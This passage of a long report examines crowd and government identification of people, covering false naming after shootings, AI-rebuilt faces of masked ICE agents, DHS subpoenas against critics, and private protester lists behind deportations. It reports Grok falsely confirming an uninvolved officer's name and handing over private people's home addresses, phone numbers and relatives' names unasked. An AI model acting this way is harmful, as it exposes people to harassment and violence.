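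Hill told Full Fact, in *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, that the first one or two comments did not worry her, but four or five hours later she faced an "onslaught of thousands of people". Some wrote that she should not be alive, and for a time a search for her name returned claims that she was a murderer. Police moved her to a safe location. Mahmood, in *Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*, told Parliament on 2 June that a male officer with no connection to the case had also received death threats and had moved to protect his family. The Police Federation (2026), the officers' staff association, condemned calls for vigilante justice and said people had widely published personal details such as home addresses.

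Musk, who has about 240 million followers on X, asked "When is this scumbag going to prison?" about one of the two people in the misused picture, according to Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to 'create havoc'*. His question probably reached far more people than any of Grok's replies. The Boston rumour also spread most when people with a following passed it on.

Hill had to start the correction herself, with a post on LinkedIn. A spokesperson for the Hampshire branch of the Police Federation then confirmed to Full Fact that neither she nor her former colleague had been at the arrest, and a later reply from Grok acknowledged the error. Hill complained that the police had been slow to help. Their public statement mentioned only "a police officer unrelated to this case". The force may have withheld her name because each officer it publicly ruled out would shorten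 the list of those who might have been there, and people were already threatening officers. But this meant that, unlike in Boston and Minneapolis, no correct name came out to replace the wrong ones.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is true

People now routinely ask chatbots to check the news. On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply. Research summarised in *Fact-check?* (2026) counted 1,555,275 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. Some users had no real doubt and tagged the bot to mock the post's author.

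Grok's answers on ordinary claims were fairly good. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and the answers from Grok-3, then the current version, matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9 percent of the time. That was nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, which was 59.3 percent of the time.

That result is weak evidence about the first hours after a shooting. A chatbot can usually check a claim about a vaccine or an election against a written record. When a name has just appeared on X, the only record is other posts there, and if most of them repeat the name, a summary of them will too. Professionals have an advantage here because they can phone someone. Full Fact settled the Southampton question by asking the Police Federation, and no search of existing posts could have settled it.

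Errors by a chatbot are also less independent than errors by people. If a hundred reporters each check a name, some will make mistakes, but probably not all the same one, and the disagreement will alert the others. People who ask Grok at about the same time are likely to get similar answers drawn from similar posts. A chatbot's answer may also rest on only a few sources without making that clear.

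Corrections have limited reach. Besides Grok, X has a system called Community Notes, in which registered volunteers attach short notes to misleading posts. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that only 7,745, about 11 percent, overlapped with Community Notes; visible corrections were comparatively rare. Grok's replies often reached small audiences, according to *Fact-check?*. That limits both the damage from a wrong reply and the benefit from a right one, unless somebody posts a screenshot as proof.

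### What AI changed

These cases do not show that AI made the crowds much faster, since crowds were already about as fast as people can repost. In Boston, a Reddit user suggested Tripathi within hours of the FBI's release, and by early morning his family could not use their phones. The wrong name in Minneapolis also spread on the day of the shooting, and Hill's four or five hours are similar.

The invented picture made a bigger difference. Without it, the Minneapolis crowd would have had a masked man and no face to search with. People would still have guessed, and they might have accused somebody on other grounds. Once the generator supplied a face, it seemed possible to identify the man, and the gun shop owner, who was about 500 miles from the shooting, became a possible suspect because he resembled the generated face. The picture also helped persuade people who had done no searching, since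 they could compare it with a photograph of Grove and see the likeness.

The apparent confirmation in Southampton had a closer precedent in 2013, when the false tweet invoked the Boston police and retweets added the authority of Politico and Newsweek. Grok's reply likewise seemed to confirm the name to anyone who asked. Journalists who spread the Tripathi rumour could feel ashamed of it, and CJR was still examining their conduct two years later. X did not respond when Full Fact and Sky News asked about Hill.

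### A tip that helped

Reddit users also helped police find a killer. On 13 December 2025 a gunman opened fire at Brown University, where Tripathi had studied, and two days later he killed a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at Brookline, near Boston. He wore a medical mask to hide his face from recognition software, used a phone that was hard to trace and switched the number plates on his rental cars. Fortune (2025) reported that the latest AI-powered surveillance was of little use in the early search.

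Police published pictures of a person of interest. A man known publicly as John had run into that person several times before the attack, and he posted on the Providence forum that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental". Other users urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he did, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2025). Police learned of the tip on 16 December, according to their affidavit. Until then they had not connected any vehicle to the suspect. They used the car to identify Claudio Neves Valente, aged 48, and found him dead in Salem, New Hampshire, on 18 December. The Rhode Island attorney general, Peter Neronha, said that John "blew this case right open".

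John had seen the man and the car himself. Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* places the car three blocks from the scene on the day of the attack. He described a vehicle and did not name anybody, so a mistake would have wasted some police time. The other Reddit users helped by sending him to the FBI. In Boston, by contrast, thousands of people who had seen nothing studied photographs that the police already had.

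### Why these cases give no error rate

Three well-known mistakes and one well-known success cannot show how often crowds are right, because these cases are famous only because something dramatic happened. Suppose that crowds name somebody after 100 incidents and are right 90 times. If journalists write about eight of the ten errors and nine of the 90 correct names, nearly half of the 17 reported cases will be errors, although the true error rate is one in ten. News coverage could also make crowds look more accurate than they are, since a wrong accusation against someone obscure, in a town with no newspaper, may never reach a reporter.

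In the laboratory photo lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, lookalikes from larger collections misled more of the students, even among those who never changed their answer. But the students worked alone with a fixed set of photographs, so the experiment did not test the effects of seeing other people's choices or continuing to search. Members of a crowd can see what others have chosen, which might correct some mistakes or spread them. They can also keep searching until they find someone who fits, which makes a false match more likely.

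To measure how often the names a crowd posts are correct, a researcher would have to record, before any official identification, every name posted after a large set of incidents, including unremarkable ones, and check the names later. The recording would have to start within hours, because people delete posts that turn out to be wrong, as happened with Grok's post about Hill. Some names could never be checked. Hampshire police had good reason not to name the officers in the footage, so a researcher could show that some of the Southampton guesses were false but might be unable to confirm any as correct.

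## Volunteers who name immigration agents, and a government that names its critics

Since 2025 volunteers have tried to identify the masked agents who arrest migrants in American cities, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to identify the people who film, follow and insult those agents. Most of the agents work for two DHS agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol. The false "unmasking" in Minneapolis was one episode in this struggle. Both sides have used face search, but each has also found many names by older methods.

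### Faces rebuilt from screenshots

Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded a website called the ICE List in June 2025. By September its volunteers had named more than 100 ICE employees, from field agents to office staff. Skinner estimated that the group had identified at least 20 agents who wore masks in videos of arrests (Ng, *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, Politico).

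An AI model generates a guess at the whole face from a video screenshot, and volunteers upload the guess to services such as PimEyes, which often return a LinkedIn or Instagram profile. They then check the match before the group posts a name. Skinner would not say which model the group used, but Manríquez reported in *Reverse Palantir* (2026) that a partner organisation runs it. In 2019 researchers at Georgetown University found that some American police departments had similarly run face searches on altered photographs and artists' sketches.

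Skinner said the method worked if at least 35 percent of the face was visible. But a generator can only invent the covered part, and Cooper and Farid found the resulting pictures unsuitable for identifying anyone.

Skinner also estimated that about 60 percent of the group's AI pictures and face searches led to the wrong person's profile. If so, volunteers had to discard about 30 wrong people to find 20 right ones, and the list's accuracy depends on how well they did it. If they accepted 95 percent of the correct matches and rejected 90 percent of the wrong ones, they would publish 38 right names and 6 wrong ones from every 100 proposed matches, so about one published name in seven would be wrong. If they rejected 99 percent of the wrong matches, that share would fall below 2 percent.

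A match is probably right if the profile lists ICE as an employer, because very few strangers with a similar face work there. Otherwise the volunteer has only the resemblance to go on, and an AI model invented much of the face. ICE did not comment on whether the names were correct.

### Names from LinkedIn and leaks

The list soon grew far beyond the names this method had produced. It held about 2,000 names by January 2026, when a DHS employee angered by the killing of Renee Good gave Skinner a staff roster. Putman, in *'ICE List' doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents* (2026), put the roster at about 2,000 frontline officers and 2,500 support staff. If the AI method had still produced only 20 names, it would account for 1 percent of the list before the leak and 0.3 percent afterwards. Even if the volunteers had unmasked ten times as many agents by then,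 the share after the leak would be about 3 percent.

WIRED examined the list's public wiki that month and found 1,580 pages on individual agents, nearly 90 percent of which cited LinkedIn. Its analysis, quoted in Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn as Kristi Noem threatens prosecutions*, also found mistakes. Some links were dead, and a person listed as active might have a profile that described them as a former legal adviser. Other entries matched agents whom ICE had already named in press releases or court records.

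AI may still have played a part in the LinkedIn share, since a face search can also end at a LinkedIn profile. But anyone can search the site for people who say they work for ICE. In 2018 the developer Sam Lavigne wrote a program that automated this search, and WikiLeaks used the results, The Washington Times (2018) reported. WikiLeaks claimed that its searchable version held as many as 9,300 profiles, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ICE List had named fewer people after eight months, even with an AI model and a leaked roster.

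AI may help more with gathering profiles than with identifying masked agents. The Daily Beast found many ICE staff, including deportation officers, on a commercial recruitment site that uses AI to collect data from LinkedIn and other websites. Its entries included personal email addresses and phone numbers, which Skinner says the ICE List does not publish.

More than 500 volunteers in the United States also help Skinner's small team. Hotel staff send guest lists, and baristas photograph the names on agents' coffee cups. Skinner publishes only names, but a guest list can also show the team where an agent is sleeping that night.

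The largest disclosure came in October 2026, when hackers calling themselves the Department of Peace released data on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors. They said they took it from an Okta sign-on service the department uses, but Okta said it had no evidence of a breach of its own systems, according to Starks's *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (2026). The transparency group Distributed Denial of Secrets published the records, and the Swiss hacker and journalist maia arson crimew built a search tool for them called Icepick. Reuters matched six people to outside records and confirmed details with three more by phone, according to Manríquez's *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (2026). The ICE List promised to add enforcement staff from the archive only after confirming them.

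| Source of the names | People named | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of masked agents, by September 2025 | about 20 | Generated the covered part of the face |
| ICE List pages that WIRED examined, January 2026 | 1,580 | Probably little, since nearly 90% cite LinkedIn |
| Roster from a DHS employee, January 2026 | about 4,500 | Nothing reported |
| Icepick archive, October 2026 | more than 41,000 | Nothing reported |

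### Naming people on the street

DHS agents have their own face-search app, Mobile Fortify, on their phones. It draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have used it on suspected undocumented immigrants and on American protesters. They usually have an advantage over Skinner's volunteers, because they can photograph an uncovered face up close and compare it with official records.

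ICE's facial recognition app still makes mistakes. During a raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman and got two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Such errors are to be expected with so large a collection. Yet ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. Skinner's group had worse pictures but treated each match as a lead to check. The agency's mistakes can also do more harm, since officers use the app to decide who should be deported.

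Agents also record people who watch them. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist in Portland, Maine, stopped for a few minutes to observe masked agents and saw one photographing another observer's number plate. Pantos was driving a car owned by their spouse, Carly Williams. Hours later, according to the couple's account in Joffe-Block's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and told her that people who did "that type of thing" were going onto a domestic terrorist watch list. DHS declined to comment on the couple's account.

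The call to Williams suggests that the agents traced the car, not the driver's face. Officers can look up a vehicle's owner from its plate, so they needed no AI to find her. In March the couple returned from Quebec in Pantos's own car, and a border officer asked Williams to describe her car and give its number. The couple concluded that the government had kept a record of the January encounter. Their conclusion rests on one conversation, but court records in a lawsuit by observers in Maine show how ICE's data on people can be used in border screening, according to Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026).

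DHS repeatedly denied having a database of protesters or domestic terrorists. In a letter to members of Congress dated 21 April, ICE's then acting director, Todd Lyons, also denied that the agency had a database of citizens protesting against it. But he wrote that information about people whom officers encounter and do not arrest "is treated as an official government record". He said ICE collects personal and biometric details to identify people it reasonably believes are involved in breaking federal law, and to protect officers. Civil liberties lawyers point out that DHS officials have described filming agents and posting the videos as doxxing. On that view, an ordinary observer may already count as a suspect. DHS and its critics could both be right about the database if officers store observers' details in the same systems as everyone else's.

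Markwayne Mullin, who followed Kristi Noem as Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress in June that his department had used face recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in New Jersey. Police and federal agents had arrested dozens of people there, some for allegedly assaulting officers. Mullin warned that "we will find you, we will arrest you", and said the warning also covered people who "verbally assault" officers. Elsewhere, many prosecutions of activists ended in dismissal or acquittal.

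### Subpoenas for anonymous critics

Face recognition can't identify somebody who posts under a pseudonym without a photo, but the platform often has their email address or phone number. DHS can demand these with an administrative subpoena, which its own officials issue without a judge's approval. Truthout, citing a complaint by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that many of these demands rest on a 1930 tariff law that lets customs officials obtain records to work out what importers owe.

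An EFF list of DHS demands to technology companies since early 2025 has 15 entries, some covering several accounts. DHS withdrew the demand in nine, often after a user went to court. Companies handed over data in three. In one of those, T-Mobile complied the same day with a demand concerning a Minnesota journalist and others. The ACLU of Pennsylvania reported that DHS had withdrawn every subpoena the group challenged in court. One of its clients had emailed a government official, learned from Google that DHS wanted his details, and then found federal agents at his door.

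These results probably make resistance look more successful than it is. Users usually learn of a subpoena only if the company tells them, so demands that companies obey without telling users rarely reach the list. Reddit alone counted 21 demands from DHS in the second half of 2025. Withdrawing a demand also lets the department avoid a ruling on whether the demand was lawful.

In 2026 federal prosecutors began using grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide whether to bring federal charges. Prosecutors can issue subpoenas in a grand jury's name without a judge's approval, and secrecy rules make these subpoenas harder to challenge. In two cases on EFF's list, DHS withdrew its own demand and a grand jury subpoena for the same user replaced it. In April prosecutors ordered Reddit to appear before a grand jury in Washington, according to The Intercept (2026). The same prosecutor signed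 the grand jury subpoenas described in Bloomberg's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*, and told the companies to send the records to an ICE office.

On 16 November four anonymous users sued to stop what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". They know of 35 grand jury subpoenas and believe there are many more, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The ACLU, which represents them, made the case public on 27 November after a judge unsealed it. It argues that prosecutors opened the investigation in bad faith to gather intelligence on dissenters and retaliate against them, violating constitutional protections for speech and privacy. The government has until 14 December to reply, and the court will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

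One of the four plaintiffs had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). An investigator could reasonably ask whether that was a call for arson, although the post continued with "Salt the earth", which sounds like rhetoric. Another plaintiff, a college student, had aimed an expletive at DHS, ICE and President Trump, which is much harder to see as a possible crime. The suit's strongest evidence of bad faith is that officials switched to secret subpoenas after users contested the open ones.

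An ICE spokesperson told Robinson for *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (2026) that the agency investigates "all credible threats" to its employees and their families, and denied any attempt to suppress speech. DHS had said its subpoena in the Reddit case concerned threats and the doxxing of officers, according to *Lawsuit* (2026), a Military.com report. One user on EFF's list had posted an officer's address, which fits the government's account better than the student's insult does, though the address was already public.

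None of this required AI, because a platform's records can lead directly to the account holder. AI could matter more if the users win, since officials could still try using language models to identify them from the same posts, without asking a platform for anything.

### How much danger officers face

Officials argue that naming agents exposes them and their families to violence. Tanya Roman, an ICE spokeswoman, told Ng that activists like Skinner were the reason agents wore masks, which were "for safety, not secrecy". Skinner doesn't believe the ICE List endangers anyone, but concedes that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. In the United States it is easy to buy most people's details using only their names.

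DHS often states the danger to officers as a percentage increase. In November 2025 it counted 238 assaults on ICE officers since 21 January, up from 19 in the same period of 2024, and called this a 1,153 percent increase. These assaults are serious, but ICE was also making many more arrests, often in the street among angry bystanders, and people can assault an officer during an arrest without knowing the officer's name. The department had also announced an 8,000 percent increase in death threats, which could mean a rise from 1 to 81 or from 100 to 8,100.

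Neither figure measures the risk from lists. To measure it, DHS would have to count the threats and attacks in which somebody used a published name, and compare officers on a list with similar officers who were not. Roman's statement to Ng described no case in which an attacker had used the ICE List. Such a case may exist, and an officer who gets a threat on a home phone has reason to be afraid even if nobody knows where the caller got the number.

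The volunteers argue that naming agents helps hold them accountable. Masked agents without name tags have taken people away, and it is hard to complain about, sue or prosecute an officer whom nobody can identify. FlokiNET, the Icelandic company that hosts Icepick, argued that federal officers "are not private individuals" while they are carrying out the deportation programme. It distinguished publishing officers' work identities from publishing their home details, which it regards as doxxing. ZeroFox, a DHS contractor that wanted the archive removed, answered that the data was stolen and could help people locate employees regardless of their duties, as Starks reported in *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (2026).

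FlokiNET's argument applies to only some of the people in the archive. It applies to a man who pulls someone into an unmarked car, but not to a clerk. By an early count, about three quarters of the 41,191 records belong to CBP and ICE. Another 6,245 belong to Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for visas and citizenship. Some of the people are contractors, and a few left the department years ago.

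Some people who oppose masks for immigration agents also object to using AI to identify them. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* calls for a complete ban on masks for officers dealing with the public, but dismisses the idea of reconstructing a face from 35 percent of it. The article argues that police should not be trusted with such a tool and that there is no reason to expect more care from activists. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to make ICE officers identify themselves, has "serious concerns" about face recognition whether police or outside groups use it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks that letting people remove their data from the internet would protect officers better than masks or a ban on publishing names.

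### Laws, blocks and a cyberattack

Federal law already makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address or personal phone number in order to threaten or intimidate the officer. It does not cover a name alone, and Ng reported that Skinner's project was legal under existing US law. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Andy Ogles, Republicans from Tennessee, introduced a bill to extend the law, partly because the Nashville mayor's office had published agents' names. The bill would set a penalty of five years in prison for publishing a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Blackburn had criticised the tax authority's use of face recognition in 2022. She supports police use of the technology but opposes its use by the public to identify ICE officials. Republican senators later announced another bill against publishing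 officers' identifying details in order to interfere with their operations.

The opposite approach is to make officers show who they are. Peters's bill, the VISIBLE Act, would do this nationally. In 2025 California banned masks for most police officers, including federal agents, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents because the state had exempted its own state police. Minnesota has asked a court to suspend masking there. If officers wore visible names or numbers, the volunteers would have much less reason to rebuild faces with AI.

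American officials cannot easily reach the people who run the lists. Skinner lives in the Netherlands and uses an Icelandic web address. He told Manríquez that he had legal advice that European data protection law allows his work, and that he had felt no local pressure in more than half a year. That advice may not cover all of his work, since his volunteers use PimEyes, which Hamburg's data protection authority considers illegal. A grand jury in Seattle indicted crimew in 2021 over earlier leaks, but she lives in Switzerland, which does not extradite citizens without their consent.

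The companies that carry the lists are easier to reach, and some act on their own. In January 2026 Meta stopped its users from posting links to the ICE List. Meta told The Daily Beast (*Trump's Pal Mark Zuckerberg Censoring Site That Names ICE & Border Patrol*) that its privacy policy forbids sharing private information, including through links. Skinner replied that the list publishes no private information and that he could still post links to people-search sites. He suspects political motives, though his evidence is circumstantial. He notes that the block came just after he had asked for tips about the Border Patrol's killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, that Meta gave money for President Trump's White House ballroom, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat behind Trump at the inauguration.

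After FlokiNET refused to remove Icepick, the site's domain registrar suspended its web address, but the site returned under a new one the same day. Bluesky temporarily blocked links to the archive and labeled them malicious. The publishers also released a copy that anyone can run on a laptop. These measures make a list harder to find, but they cannot remove copies that people already have.

Apple was more effective, because people get iPhone apps mainly through its store. According to Tech Policy Press, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting ICE agents' locations, saying people might use it to harm officers. In April 2026 a federal judge barred the government from pressing Apple to keep out Eyes Up, another app for watching ICE. But the order bound only the government, and Apple has not restored either app.

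Somebody also attacked the ICE List, flooding the site with junk traffic hours after Skinner announced the leaked roster. This denial-of-service attack knocked it offline for several days. The traffic seemed to come through Russian servers, but Skinner thought the attackers had simply rented them because they were cheap. He estimated that the attack cost a couple of thousand dollars. Nobody has shown who paid, and at that price it could have been a government or one angry person.

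### What happened to the people named

Skinner favours "public shaming and public accountability". He wants communities to use the list to refuse service to agents, a mild form of digital vigilantism. He ultimately wants to bring agents to court, but told Manríquez he did not expect that to happen in the United States before 2028. The group has sent photographs and videos to New York's attorney general. No public reporting has linked criminal charges or disciplinary cases against agents to the ICE List, although ICE could have disciplined somebody without announcing it.

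There is also no sign that the lists have changed how agents behave. Agents still wear masks, and officials cite the lists as the reason. The lists cannot be why agents started, because agents were already masked in the videos Skinner's volunteers used, but the lists may make it harder to persuade agents to stop. The leaked data has been useful to reporters and researchers. Reason used Icepick to describe how ICE places liaison officers with American military commands, and a researcher told Starks that direct phone numbers and email addresses make public-records requests much more likely to succeed.

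The people the government identified felt the effects sooner, and no charges were needed. Pantos told Joffe-Block that they were too frightened to observe ICE again. Other observers said they had lost Global Entry, a program for faster border checks, after dealing with federal agents.

David Streever of Rochester, New York, emailed Lyons after federal officers shot dead two observers in Minneapolis. He compared Lyons to a Nazi and predicted that Lyons's conscience would torment him. Five months later, agents looked for Streever at his home, an airport and a hotel, and left a notice at his house saying he might be breaking federal law. DHS defended the investigation by pointing to a rise in threats against officials, but never claimed in court that the email was a threat it could prosecute. DHS closed the case in late June, before Streever sued.

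Judge Contreras ruled in September that the government had probably violated Streever's right to free speech and that fear of an investigation was forcing him to censor himself (NPR, *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*, 2026). The judge barred DHS and ICE from acting on the notice or sending similar ones while the case continues, but the order protects only Streever.

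## Private lists that lead to dismissal, deportation or harassment

DHS knew about David Streever because he had emailed one of its officials, but in 2025 it used an anonymous website to find many of the foreign students and academics it investigated. Private groups have always been able to list people they want punished, but a list does no harm until somebody acts on it. An employer can dismiss someone on the list, and an immigration officer can detain a foreign student. A stranger has no such authority and must find out where someone lives before harassing them at home.

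### From a name to an address

In the United States, a stranger can usually buy someone's address from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Some brokers copy public records, link each record to a person and sell the result online for a few dollars or less. Sherman (2026) notes in *Dear Chatbots*, an essay for EPIC, that to see the paper record, a stranger had to know roughly where the person lived and visit a government office. Stalkers and violent partners have used data brokers for decades to find their victims.

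Victims have little legal protection against the sale of their personal information. In *Outfoxing Doxing*, Sanford describes a New Hampshire case in which a man found a woman's work address through a website and murdered her there. Her mother sued the website, and the court held that a work address is not private if the public can readily observe it. Some states have since made doxxing a crime. In Kentucky, the maximum sentence is twenty years if the victim suffers bodily harm.

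Chatbots can now look up people's home addresses. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok returned the correct current home address for ten of them, an old address for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it returned other people's details, often as a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses. It refused outright only once. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, including children, without being asked for them.

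Ten out of 33 is 30 percent, but with so few names the true rate could plausibly be between about 17 and 47 percent. A stalker who knows the victim's age or city could discard most of the wrong addresses, but someone angered by a post who knows only its author's name might turn up at the home of another person with the same name.

Grok gave addresses that were already available. Its answers cited a data broker for some of them, and anyone could have bought the same records. Grok compared crowded and contradictory databases with social media, workplace and school pages, at no charge. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined Futurism's requests, but when Sherman asked Gemini where else he might look, it named several companies that sell addresses. ChatGPT at first described only the kinds of source, then named ten companies when he asked for them. He acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would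 also have led him to such companies, so a refusal by one chatbot delays a determined person by perhaps a minute.

### Canary Mission and Betar

Protests spread across American campuses after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website, has published profiles of more than 5,000 people, many of them students and academics who took the Palestinian side. The group says it documents people who "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews" and also investigates the far right. It denies working with any government agency, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025). Critics say its anonymity and doxxing have created a climate of fear.

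Betar, a right-wing Zionist group, openly asked for deportations. Its spokesman, Daniel Levy, calls the group "mainstream Zionism". The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, lists Betar as extremist but has also supported revoking the visas of foreign student activists. Some groups that want deportations say they are targeting students who occupy buildings or incite violence against Jewish students, not those who only march.

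Face search entered the campaign in January 2025, when a video of a New York rally showed a woman with only her eyes visible. Days later, pictures of her whole face were circulating with her name and employer. Stellar Technologies, a small company that software engineer Eliyahu Hawila had started in his Brooklyn apartment, said its program NesherAI had identified her. The Associated Press reported the case in *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation*, published by ABC News. Pro-Israel groups claimed that her employer soon fired her. The employer would confirm only that she had not worked there since early that year, which suggests the match was right but does not explain why she left.

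Hawila also demonstrated the program for a reporter. It matched a fully masked protester, who had confronted him at a march, with publicity photographs of a woman who described herself online as a New York artist. Hawila said he would report her to the police for assault. The report does not say whether the match was correct, and nobody has published an error rate for NesherAI. NIST found that face recognition software misses more true matches when people wear masks, so a program that still names somebody in a full mask may be accepting weak matches.

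It is also uncertain how many names the program added to Betar's list. In March 2025 Levy told the Associated Press that NesherAI had identified some of the people Betar wanted deported. Betar later settled with New York's attorney general, who had accused it of trying to intimidate pro-Palestinian activists. In the settlement, Betar maintained that it had not used the face recognition it had boasted of, according to JTA's *Militant pro-Israel group Betar US to halt NY operations after settlement* (2026). The boast and the denial can both be true only if Hawila ran the searches himself and passed on the names, as he says he did with several groups. The settlement requires Betar to stop activities that threaten or intimidate Muslim, Jewish and Palestinian activists, Newsday reported.

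### How immigration officials used the lists

President Trump had promised to deport foreign protesters, and a White House fact sheet of January 2025 told them that "we will find you, and we will deport you". The government had the power to deport them but no ready list of whom to look for. Peter Hatch had run the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, since 2019, and nobody had ever asked him to review protest activity.

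University professors sued the government in March 2025, and *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (Young, 2025) sets out what a federal judge in Boston found after nine days of evidence. In early March, DHS leaders told Hatch to go through the names on Canary Mission's website, which he had never heard of. His ordinary units could not handle 5,000 names, so he took analysts off counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade cases and formed a "Tiger Team". Most of the team's names came from Canary Mission, and others came from Betar's website and senior officials. Hatch testified that more than three quarters of his unit's referrals began with Canary Mission, according to JTA.

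| Step | Who took it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Profile on Canary Mission's website | Anonymous private group | More than 5,000 people |
| Intelligence report | HSI's Tiger Team | Fewer than 250 people |
| Referral to the State Department | HSI's National Security Division | Between 10 and 50 by June 2025 |
| Memo asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to act | State Department | 15 to 20, nearly all approved |

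At most about one name in a hundred on the website therefore led to a referral. Many of those listed were American citizens, whom the government cannot deport. The team also dropped people it could not identify and people who had not attended a protest. The last row leaves out some cases, because officials below Rubio could revoke a student's visa themselves.

Hatch said that Canary Mission was not "an authoritative source" and that his analysts checked its information independently. If the website attributed an article to a student, they confirmed that the student had written it but did not judge whether it was antisemitic. Andre Watson, who signed the referrals, testified that he did not judge that either. John Armstrong, who received them at the State Department, had no guidance on what counts as antisemitism. He considered it "just a dodge" to say that one opposes only Israel, although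 according to his department's website, ordinary criticism of Israel is not antisemitic. The accusation of antisemitism, which mattered most, could therefore pass from a private website to a cabinet member without anyone checking it.

The case of Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, went from report to arrest in two days. HSI finished its report on him on 6 March, quoting a Canary Mission article and recording no criminal history. Armstrong warned Rubio that DHS had found no legal ground for removing Khalil except a power covering people whose presence harms American foreign policy, and that he knew of no earlier use of that power. Another court later learned of four uses before 2025, none of them over speech in the United States. Rubio approved using the power against Khalil on 8 March, and agents arrested him that evening in the lobby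 of his apartment building.

Officials identified Khalil correctly, but some of what they said about him was unfounded. The White House press secretary told reporters that he had distributed pro-Hamas flyers, but HSI had reported no evidence of this. According to ABC News, a British student at Columbia worried about a similar accusation after someone left flyers praising the Hamas attack in a campus lounge and a classmate blamed everyone in the room and photographed them.

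Betar claimed credit for Khalil's arrest, according to GBH News' *Pro-Palestinian activists under increased surveillance on Massachusetts campuses* (2025), and Khalil had topped the list Betar said it gave to officials. The claim is weak, because he had negotiated with the university in public and HSI's report drew on news articles and social media as well as Canary Mission. But a federal judge traced at least one protester's detention directly to a Betar post, JTA reported. DHS had said in March that ICE was not "working with" Betar. That may have been literally true but misleading, because officials can read a group's website without working with the group.

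### What the courts decided

Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that foreigners lawfully in the United States have the same free speech rights as citizens. He found by clear and convincing evidence that Rubio, then Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and their subordinates had acted together "intentionally to chill" the speech of the professors' foreign members. He made no finding about whether Canary Mission's profiles were true.

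The arrests also silenced people who were not arrested. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, cancelled trips abroad, stopped attending protests and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel. A count of referrals does not include such effects, which may have served the government's aim more than the few dozen cases themselves.

The government denies having any such policy. A Justice Department lawyer called it "a product of the imagination and creative conjuring of the plaintiffs", as quoted in NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. Rubio had argued that free speech was irrelevant because nobody has a right to a visa and the government could have refused one to a Hamas supporter initially. Young answered that the First Amendment protects people who are already lawfully in the country, and that criticism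 of Israel, even vile criticism, is not support for Hamas.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Both sides have appealed. Young refused the professors an injunction, and they still want one because the government continues to claim the right to use the same legal powers. Their brief, AAUP (2026), also answers the argument that immigration law bars this kind of court from hearing such cases. Both sides had finished their written arguments by late November 2026, but the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

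A separate ruling in August 2026, *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), went further. It held that the statutes themselves are unconstitutional where the government uses them to cancel visas or start deportations over pro-Palestinian speech. If higher courts agree, a website could still publish names, but the government could no longer use those statutes to deport people for the pro-Palestinian speech reported there.

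Judges released all the best-known students whom agents had detained, JTA reported in July 2025. But an immigration court ruled separately that November that one of them, the Georgetown scholar Badar Khan Suri, could be deported, according to The Hoya's *DHS Investigated Khan Suri's Social Media, Writing Before Detaining Him, Documents Confirm*.

### Dismissals after Charlie Kirk's killing

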